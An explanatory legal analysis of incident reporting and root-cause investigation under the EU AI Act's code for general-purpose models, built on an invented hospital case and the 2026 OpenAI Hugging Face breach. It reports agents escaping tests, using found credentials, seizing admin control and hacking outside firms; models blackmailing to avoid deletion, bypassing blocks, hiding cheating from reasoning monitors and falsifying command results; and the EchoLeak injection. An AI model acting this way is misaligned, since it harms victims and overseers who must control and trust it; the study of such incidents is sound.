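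Signatories must keep other documents longer, including detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, which they keep for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market. Even after a company has deleted the incident file, investigators may therefore still be able to learn which safeguards the model had.

### Changes to the safety framework and the Model Report

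A serious incident may also require a Signatory to revise its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models, and the Model Report on the model involved.

Measure 1.3 requires a company to conduct a Framework assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that its adherence to the Framework has been materially undermined. Examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses, but only if they are likely to indicate that the systemic risks from at least one model are unacceptable. An agent breaking into hospital systems would probably meet that test, while one patient's bad reaction to a chatbot's advice might not.

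The assessment covers whether the Framework was adequate and whether the company adhered to it. If the Framework did not address the possibility that agents might use passwords they came across, it was inadequate. If it required a test for this and staff skipped the test, the company did not adhere to it, and must record the lapse, the reason and the measures needed to prevent another. The company then updates the Framework as appropriate, without undue delay, with a changelog, and gives the AI Office access to the updated version within five business days of internal approval. The METR (2025) template for such frameworks has separate headings for assessment triggers and the changelog.

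The threshold for updating the Model Report looks lower. Measure 7.6 requires an update when something has materially undermined the company's justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. Its examples include serious incidents and near misses "involving the model or a similar model", without the qualification in Measure 1.3. These examples only illustrate the general test, so the better reading is that an incident requires an update only if it undermines the justification. Read in isolation, they would require an update after every near miss, which would be unworkable for a widely used model. A cautious company would write a dated note after each serious incident on whether it undermined the justification, and would review near misses in batches.

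If the full risk assessment behind an update shows unacceptable risks, the company must take appropriate measures before proceeding, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The updated report can refer to incident reports already filed instead of repeating them. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the updated report, but must complete it before deliberately changing the model. In the hospital example, if the company's fix is to retrain the model, the incident stays unresolved until that report is ready, unless other measures are sufficient.

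Because both Measures cover incidents involving similar models, an incident at one company may require another to review its own documents. But the AI Office treats incident reports as confidential, so the second company may have to rely on press coverage or on what the AI Office chooses to tell it.

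## Finding out what part the model played

The final report on the hospital outage has to explain why an agent told to delete unused accounts logged in to the patient-record system and overwrote part of it. Point 8 of Measure 9.2 calls this explanation a root cause analysis. According to act legal's reproduction of the point, the analysis describes the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of the company's safeguards against systemic risk.

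An agent's outputs include its commands, so the analysis should identify the command that damaged the database and the earlier ones that made it possible. The company does not have to settle on a single cause, because the Code refers to factors in the plural. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) criticized an earlier draft for not describing how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information it should rest on. The final Code does not specify these either.

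### Kinds of cause and kinds of evidence

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
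- Contextual factors belong to one particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many privileges or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The label does not imply that a model thinks as people do.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain because the other factors produce them. A company that writes only "the agent misunderstood its task" has described the failure without explaining it. In the hospital example, the agent's cognitive error was to treat finding a password as permission to use it. The contractor's script that contained the password is a contextual factor, and whatever in training made the model so ready to use it is a system factor.

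For an investigator, the work comes down to five questions, and much of the evidence lies outside the provider's hands.

| Question | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model produce the output? | Activity logs, version records | Provider and customer |
| Would it do so again? | The same model version, the saved inputs, a copy of the environment | Provider (model), customer (environment) |
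| What in the prompt, tools or software contributed? | System prompt, tool descriptions and results, filter logs | Mostly the customer |
| What in training contributed? | Training data, change logs, earlier versions | Provider |
| Would the harm have happened anyway? | Records of what happened after the output | Customer, victim or public authorities |

### Did this model produce the output?

A complete activity log records every input and output of the model and of each component around it, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's work. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store such logs by default, with timestamps, anonymised session identifiers and the exact version of each component. The Signatory in the hospital example can then compare the contractor's list of commands with its own record of the same requests. Any command on the contractor's list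 that the model never sent came from a person or another program.

Finding the relevant entries can take a lot of work. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents across six of them. These were the company's own tests, and it knew their instructions and could read them freely.

Providers also delete logs after a set period. In August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. An agent that malfunctions during legitimate use may not trigger the longer period. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, so after an incident they would depend entirely on the customer's logs. Hospitals and banks have obvious reasons to want such an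 agreement, and an incident there is more likely than most to be serious.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money, use people's accounts or view weapon-related material, even before anyone reports an incident. The Code does not require this. A Signatory could partly achieve this by contract, for instance by letting a customer opt out of storage only if the customer keeps its own logs for a year and hands them over after an incident.

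### Would it do so again?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. One replay that goes well therefore proves little. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is about a 37% chance that 100 replays will all go well, and it takes about 300 replays to reduce that chance to 5%. A fault that appears once in 300 runs may still matter for a model with thousands of business customers.

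To replay an agent's session, investigators need at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, since a website or database will have changed. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the missing responses. Investigators also need the same model version and settings, including the one that controls randomness.

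The company may have made that version unavailable. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model chiefly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. Outside investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Restricting a dangerous model is a sound security measure, but it prevents the most direct test of whether the model would do the same thing again. A Signatory could allow that test while limiting the risk by keeping an isolated copy that a few named investigators may run.

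A replay may also mislead if the model picks up signs that the setting is artificial. The Alignment Forum post cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. If the hospital agent behaves better or worse in a replay with dummy patients than it would with real ones, the measured rate will be wrong.

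### What in the prompt, tools or software contributed?

Once investigators can reproduce the behaviour, they can change one condition at a time and see how often it still occurs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a method in which an AI investigator measures a baseline rate, then alters the prompt and collects the same number of responses again. Every batch is graded with the same question, so the effects of different changes can be compared directly.

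Suppose the Signatory runs the contractor's session 200 times under each of four conditions, with invented results:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent entered the records system |
|---|---|
| Original session | 60 of 200 |
| Added instruction to stop and ask when access is refused | 8 of 200 |
| Password removed from the script | 0 of 200 |
| Original session, previous version of the model | 14 of 200 |

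If the true rate in the original session is 30%, a batch of 200 runs will usually show between 47 and 73 cases, so the drop to eight is far too large to be chance. Where 200 runs produced no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the agent might occasionally find another way in.

The analysis should include the contractor's script, which held the password, and the contractor's instructions, which did not mention refusals. It should also include the model's readiness to use a password that nobody had authorised it to use, even though the company would be tempted to blame the contractor after seeing the results. The company can change that readiness for every customer at once.

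A small part of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the Alignment Forum post summarises, studied why models in fictional scenarios blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. An investigator who looked only at the blackmail might have concluded that the model was determined to survive, and missed the effect of the instruction.

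Tools need the same scrutiny. The agent may have had more access than its task required, or it may have read text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse the case from public information. They could tell that the software around the model had not filtered out the email. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for the user's request or had recognised the attack and complied anyway. That would have required the logs, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences, which were not public.

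The analysis of safeguards should distinguish a filter that failed to trigger from one that somebody got around, because the repairs differ. In the hospital example, the company's filter might be designed to detect users who ask for help with hacking, in which case it would have missed an agent that nobody had asked to hack anything. The investigators can check this by running the saved session through the filter. A filter that staff or a customer had switched off doesn't fit neatly under "failure" or "circumvention", but it is plainly a contributing factor and the company should report it.

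### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and investigators can sometimes learn from it why a model acted as it did. OpenAI's models, for example, wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. But Ezell and colleagues, citing research from 2023, note that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output. Training can widen this gap. When developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

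Macar and colleagues found a related problem in the blackmail scenarios, where sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it went on to blackmail someone. A reasoning trace is therefore best used to suggest explanations, which replays can then test.

The Alignment Forum post describes such a test on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add a file to a software project, but existing errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

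The investigators tested whether this was the real motive. If it was, the workaround should become rarer as they reduced the number of errors, and it did. If the model had simply misread its instructions, it should sometimes have advised a third party to leave the errors alone, and it never did. They then gave it a chance to hide its shortcut by choosing a narrow review of its work, but it did not choose one more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was working against its developers, though they said the last test could have missed something.

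Point 8 does not require companies to report a motive, but the right remedy may depend on one. If an agent deleted a monitoring tool because it thought the tool was slowing the system down, requiring human approval for deletions should be enough. If it deleted the tool to escape monitoring, it might look for a way around that rule. The post describes ten alarming cases with innocent explanations, so a company should be slow to attribute intent. But the company also has a commercial interest in the innocent explanation, so the AI Office should ask what tests support it.

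### What in training contributed?

The provider holds almost all the evidence about training, but this evidence is the hardest to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Even with full access to the model and its training records, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have done harm in combination.

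The cheapest method is to compare versions of the model. In the invented results above, the current version entered the records system about four times as often as the previous one, and a log of the changes between them would narrow the search for the reason. Investigators can also use another model to search the training data for similar episodes and see whether training rewarded them. The most convincing test is an ablation, in which developers retrain the model without the suspect data and check whether the behaviour disappears. For a leading model, that could cost far more than the rest of the investigation.

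Many companies will therefore reach the final report with only a partial answer about training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month after the company disclosed its own test incidents, attributed them to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. One was motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a convenient conclusion. The company said its in-depth analysis was still under way. This diagnosis would suit an intermediate report, but it describes how the models behaved without identifying what in training produced the behaviour.

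Signatories report to the best of their knowledge, so an honest hypothesis can satisfy point 8. The Signatory should label it as a hypothesis, list the tests it ran, and say which tests it did not run and why.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

An incident usually has several causes that pass the Commission's but-for test. The patient in the hospital example would probably have lived if the agent had left the database alone, if the contractor had not put a password in a script, or if a nurse had asked her about allergies. Finding that the nurse did not ask does not rule out the model as a cause.

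Evidence that the outage made no difference could break the causal link. For example, the hospital may never have recorded the allergy, in which case no warning would have appeared even with the system working. Only the hospital can establish that, from its restored records, so the Signatory should ask it and report the answer with its source.

The model's part is harder to judge when the harm follows advice. If a man takes a lethal dose after a chatbot recommends it, running the model again can show whether it regularly gives such advice, which matters for prevention but hardly at all for explaining this death. It can't show what he would have done without the recommendation. His search history or messages to friends might, but the police or his family will have them. The company can still complete point 8, which covers how the output came about, and leave the question of the man's intentions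 to a coroner.

### Leaving the analysis to other models

Incidents that involve many agents produce more text than people can read. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face breach had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them.

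There was also something like a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped read the transcripts and accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to spell out that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident it would have detected a lie. The team could not have finished the work in the time available without AI help.

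A Signatory can reduce these risks by using a model from another developer, having people read a random sample of transcripts, and planting a few known cases to see whether the analysis finds them. The report to the AI Office should state which findings a person checked and whether the agents could have tampered with the records. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had falsified, although every example it found was a small and obvious trial.

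### Who investigates

Commitment 9 leaves the investigation to the Signatory, which knows the model best and has the most to lose from the findings. On 28 July 2026, METR called on companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and examine the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead the work or at least review it closely. METR has an interest in the proposal because it does this kind of work, though it takes no payment from companies for it.

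The day after that call, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for investigating the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The table compares what METR had asked for in general with what it received.

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol available |
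| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Origins of the behaviour in training out of scope |

OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although it says agents also misused its systems before and after those dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on matters such as the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning. The questions did not cover how well safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The independent report could therefore have supplied the inputs and outputs for point 8, but not the information on failed safeguards or the contribution of training, and it could have supplied nothing for point 9.

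OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for METR to review. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. With the extra time and transcripts, METR changed its findings and substantially revised its report. OpenAI also covered roughly $400,000 of computing for the analysis. A company that gives outside reviewers two days and a sample it selected itself should not expect the AI Office to put much weight on their agreement.

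OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that concern about deterring other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

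Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the team posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were harsher. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the work independent when the company can redact the report and choose not to invite the same people again. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return when the data proved insufficient. The objection about future invitations is the strongest, because better access at one company would not remove it.

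OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It is 37 pages long and the independent analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security firm CrowdStrike among the advisers who validated key findings. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside METR's remit, so the independent analysis is not an audit of OpenAI's report.

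Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its test incidents. Under the terms Anthropic described in September 2026, the investigation has an initial period of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the incident window, and employees may share confidential information. Anthropic also wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But these are still private arrangements, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

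Generous access does not guarantee an informative public report either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the pace of research, not an incident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

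That reason for secrecy is much weaker when the reader is the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. A Signatory that commissioned outside investigators could attach their full private report and the terms of their access to its final report. If it does not, the AI Office can ask for both, and it can appoint its own experts, who do not rely on the company to invite them back.

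## The 2026 Hugging Face breach set against the Code's calendar

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and breached the systems of the hosting platform Hugging Face. According to Euractiv, and to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, but neither the report nor its filing date is public. Outsiders have only the dates that companies choose to publish, so they can't work out every deadline as they could with the invented dates in the hospital example.

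The deadlines below are therefore reconstructed by applying Measure 9.3 to published dates. This reconstruction assumes that the breach was reportable, which lawyers dispute, and that the five-day window for a serious cybersecurity breach applied.

### The published dates

Most of the dates come from two documents OpenAI released on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

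| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team notices odd activity by an agent, including internet access it should not have had |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents take control of one of its internal systems |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
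| 10 to 13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it announced the incident, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered the agent. In a message the next day, OpenAI asked only whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI therefore knew about the incident for three days without knowing that its models were involved.

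On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two cases were "likely related", which meets the Code's test of suspecting a link "with reasonable likelihood". OpenAI publicly treated the link as established a day later, so it makes almost no difference here whether the reporting deadlines run from suspicion or from confirmation.

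### Counting from 20 July

The five-day deadline, counted from Monday 20 July, falls on Saturday 25 July. The other dates follow from it if OpenAI filed on the last permitted day and considered the incident resolved when it published its technical report.

| Filing | Due | What OpenAI had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Saturday 25 July | A first account, on 21 July |
| First intermediate report | Saturday 22 August | Corrections and additions, on 28 and 29 July |
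| Final report | Sunday 25 October | The technical report, on 26 August |

All three dates fall on a weekend, so each would move to the following Monday if the EU's general rules on deadlines applied. If OpenAI made the link on the evening of 20 July in California, it was already 21 July in Brussels, which could extend the deadline for the initial report by a day.

The initial report would have had large gaps. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. On 24 July, the day before the reconstructed deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date for it. These gaps would not have excused a late filing, because the initial report does not have to explain the cause.

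The announcement of 21 July could not simply have served as the report. It gave no start or end date for the breach, which is the first thing Measure 9.2 asks for. It also needed correcting within a week:

- **Model.** OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". On 28 July, it wrote that the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.
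- **Harm.** On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident.
- **Response.** By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported the whole family of research models shut down. On 29 July, they shut down one more version that they had since identified.

Under the Code, a company that filed its initial report on 25 July could have left these changes until 22 August. The correction about the model should have come sooner, because whether a company ever intended to sell a model bears on whether the Act covers it. The AI Office could otherwise have had the wrong description of the most contested legal point in the case for four weeks.

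OpenAI published its explanation of the cause 37 days after it made the link. On the calendar above, the AI Office might have waited 97 days for the same explanation in a final report. The Code's deadlines are therefore not obviously too short for a company with OpenAI's resources, at least for this kind of explanation. They would have brought the explanation forward only if OpenAI had put its early findings in the update due on 22 August.

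### Earlier awareness dates

Several events before 20 July could also arguably have started the reporting period. The table gives the deadlines for each, again allowing five days for the initial report and four weeks for the update.

| Awareness dated to | What OpenAI knew | Initial report due | First update due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | One team had seen an agent get around its restrictions | 31 May | 28 June |
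| 27 June | Staff had traced an alert to agents in a test | 2 July | 30 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system | 10 July | 7 August |
| 17 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | 22 July | 19 August |
| 19 July | Agents were active in OpenAI's own systems again | 24 July | 21 August |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably breached Hugging Face | 25 July | 22 August |

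The Hugging Face breach had not yet happened on the first three dates, so none of them can be the date of awareness of it. These dates matter only if what the agents did inside OpenAI was itself a serious incident.

The strongest candidate for the start of the reporting period is 5 July, when the company took an internal system offline after responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. A break-in at the provider itself can fall under the five-day window, since the Code's own example, the exfiltration of model weights, would usually happen there. On this reading, the report was due on 10 July, the day one agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the others and the day before agents got into Hugging Face's production servers.

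A report to Brussels would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, but writing one might have helped. The company would have had to set out the chain of events, which would have given the drafter reason to ask who had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of its agents' behaviour, although one team had noticed some of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

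OpenAI could reasonably have concluded in early July that it had nothing to report. The Code does not define a "serious" breach, the known damage on 5 July was an outage and a compromised system inside one company, and OpenAI had tests running again two days later. If companies had to report every agent that defeated a control during a test, the AI Office would receive a great many reports, most of them about weaknesses that staff had already fixed. Not reporting became much harder to defend once the same kind of behaviour had reached another company's servers. The events of May, June and early July then belonged in the Hugging Face report as part of the chain of events.

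May and June are weaker starting points because the people who saw the activity knew that agents were behaving badly but had no evidence of serious damage.

Starting the clock for the Hugging Face breach on 17 July would move the deadline by only three days, and it would contradict the Code's wording by treating knowledge of the incident as enough. A critic could still argue that OpenAI should have suspected its own agents that day, since Hugging Face had described an autonomous agent and OpenAI had dealt with runaway agents less than two weeks earlier. But the clock does not start when a company should have known, so this argument would instead support a complaint about how OpenAI searched for incidents.

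The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access to a group of servers that day. OpenAI did not connect it to Hugging Face until the 20th. A cautious company would still have counted the deadline from the 19th and filed one report on both events by Friday 24 July, which would also have avoided filing on a weekend.

All the deadlines counted from 17 July or later fall after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. If OpenAI filed a formal report that day, the report was on time unless the events of early July or before were themselves reportable.

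### When the incident ended

The final report's due date is much less certain. Hugging Face had removed the intruder by 16 July, and if that resolved the incident, the report was due on 14 September. If the incident instead ended when OpenAI shut down the models, it could have ended on 23, 25 or 29 July, making the report due on 21, 23 or 27 September respectively. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible on 25 July, so on that reading it could have resolved the incident on the day its initial report was due.

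The July dates are hard to accept as resolution dates because the Code treats an incident as resolved only once the Signatory has both dealt with the harm and assessed the systemic risks. On 28 July, OpenAI was still planning to take its findings to its internal safety bodies once the review was complete.

Even 26 August may be too early to count the incident as resolved. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan of action for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and some of that work had not yet been done. The company was also still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing. If the incident is resolved only when the last corrective measure is in place, further updates may have been due on 19 September, 17 October and 14 November, and another would be due on 12 December. The AI Office will know which resolution date OpenAI chose only if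 the company told it.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) dates the company's disclosure to Thursday 30 July, while Fortune (2026) dates it to Friday 31 July, probably because of the time difference.

Anthropic's date of awareness is harder to establish than OpenAI's. The company found the incidents by reviewing its own test records, so it must have known about them before it published. If it became aware on 30 July, the latest possible date, its initial report was due on 4 August, but the real deadline was probably earlier. Because all three break-ins happened in the same kind of test, Anthropic could probably have covered them in a single series of reports if it kept to the timetable for the first one it discovered.

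Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Code's deadlines do not bind it. If the Act covers this case, Meta had to report it "without undue delay", but no published calendar specifies how many days that allows a company outside the Code.

### What the authorities did

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before the incidents became public. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and published on the 21st, so if the officials were right, it told the Commission within about a day, at least four days before the reconstructed deadline. That briefing would have given the AI Office the most urgent information early, even if the formal report came later. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more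 formally.

It had few means of doing so at that point. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, eight days after 25 July. A late initial report from OpenAI would also have fallen within the AI Office's first-year grace period for Signatories, but the update due on 22 August came after that period ended. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

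The first formal requests for information went out in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, so this round went beyond companies with known incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

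On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as saying that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding these insufficient. Virkkunen named neither company in her speeches. Stanciuc places the requests to the two companies in October, which suggests a second round after the one in August, though the accounts may overlap.

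According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. An initial report should already include this information, because it has to identify the victims or the affected group. If the AI Office still had to ask more than ten weeks after OpenAI made the link, either the filing lacked detail on this point or OpenAI did not yet know.

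In the United States, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of its technical report, and Axios reports that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those requests may protect evidence that the Code's five-year rule would not cover, such as messages that nobody at OpenAI has gathered into an incident file.

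In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its requests. Any formal proceedings may not settle when OpenAI's reporting period began or whether it filed in time, because the people who described the plans mentioned a failure to assess risks, not a late report.

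## Filing alongside EU cybersecurity and data-breach notifications

A Signatory that reports a cybersecurity breach to the AI Office may also have to report it to other authorities, under EU laws with deadlines set in hours instead of days. The four most important laws cover personal data, essential services, finance and software products. All four let a company report in stages, so a legal department that has handled a data breach already knows the method Commitment 9 uses, but the deadlines differ.

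### Personal data: the GDPR

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. It need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline in hours.

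*Notification of data breaches*, a page from the Greek data protection authority (HDPA), lists what a notification contains: the nature and scope of the breach, the categories of people affected, the cause and consequences, and the measures taken. A controller that lacks some of this information can send it in phases, without undue further delay. The GDPR sets no date for the last phase and does not require a closing report. It does require the controller to document every breach, even one too minor to notify, so that the authority can check the decision whether to notify. Commitment 9 does not require Signatories to document events they decide not to report.

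If the risk to people is high, the controller must also inform them, as lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. The Code does not require Signatories to inform victims.

### Essential services: NIS2

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. It generally covers those of at least medium size, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Developing AI models does not by itself bring a company under NIS2, but the company may be covered if, for example, it counts as a cloud computing provider.

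NIS2 applies to "significant" incidents, which a chart by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes as events that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or damage to people or organisations. The words "could cause" make this threshold lower than the AI Act's. A break-in that did no damage might therefore be significant under NIS2 but only a near miss on the narrow reading of the Code.

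The organisation reports to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority. Article 23(4), as reproduced by Springlex (2022), a site that republishes EU legislation, sets out these stages:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. Where applicable, it states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
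- Within 72 hours, also counted from awareness, it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact and any available technical traces of the attack.
- It sends an intermediate report only if the authority requests one.
- It sends a final report within one month of the 72-hour notification, covering the likely root cause and the countermeasures.

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then the final report within one month of handling the incident. The authority must respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, guidance, according to Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, a law firm's copy of the NIS2 text. The AI Office has no corresponding duty to answer an initial report. NIS2 also provides that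 notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. That protection is binding law, unlike the Code's recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Finance: DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms, which report to their financial supervisor. A firm first decides whether an incident is "major", based on criteria such as how many clients it affects and how long it lasts. Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025) reproduces the deadlines: the initial notification is due within four hours of that classification, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The final report is due one month after the latest intermediate report, under *Commission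 Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (EUR-Lex, 2025).

The EU's financial supervisory authorities first proposed counting all the later deadlines from the classification of the incident. After a consultation, they counted each from the previous filing instead. According to a Council of the EU document, this gives firms up to 24 more hours for the intermediate report and at least 72 more for the final one. A firm that files early also brings forward its next deadline. Under the Code, filing the initial report early likewise brings forward the deadline for the first intermediate report, which is due four weeks later, but not the deadline for the final report.

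DORA also sets rules on two points that the Code leaves open. If a firm decides only after the first 24 hours that an incident is major, it has four hours from that decision to file. When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms can file by noon on the next working day.

### Software products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The newest of the four schemes, reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), took effect on 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning software and connected devices, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using) and severe incidents affecting the product's security. Unlike DORA and NIS2, the CRA applies according to the product, so it may cover a Signatory's desktop or phone app even if the company falls outside NIS2.

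The European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act* lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, and 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability. The 14-day deadline is the closest parallel to the Code's, because both run from progress on the problem rather than from an earlier filing.

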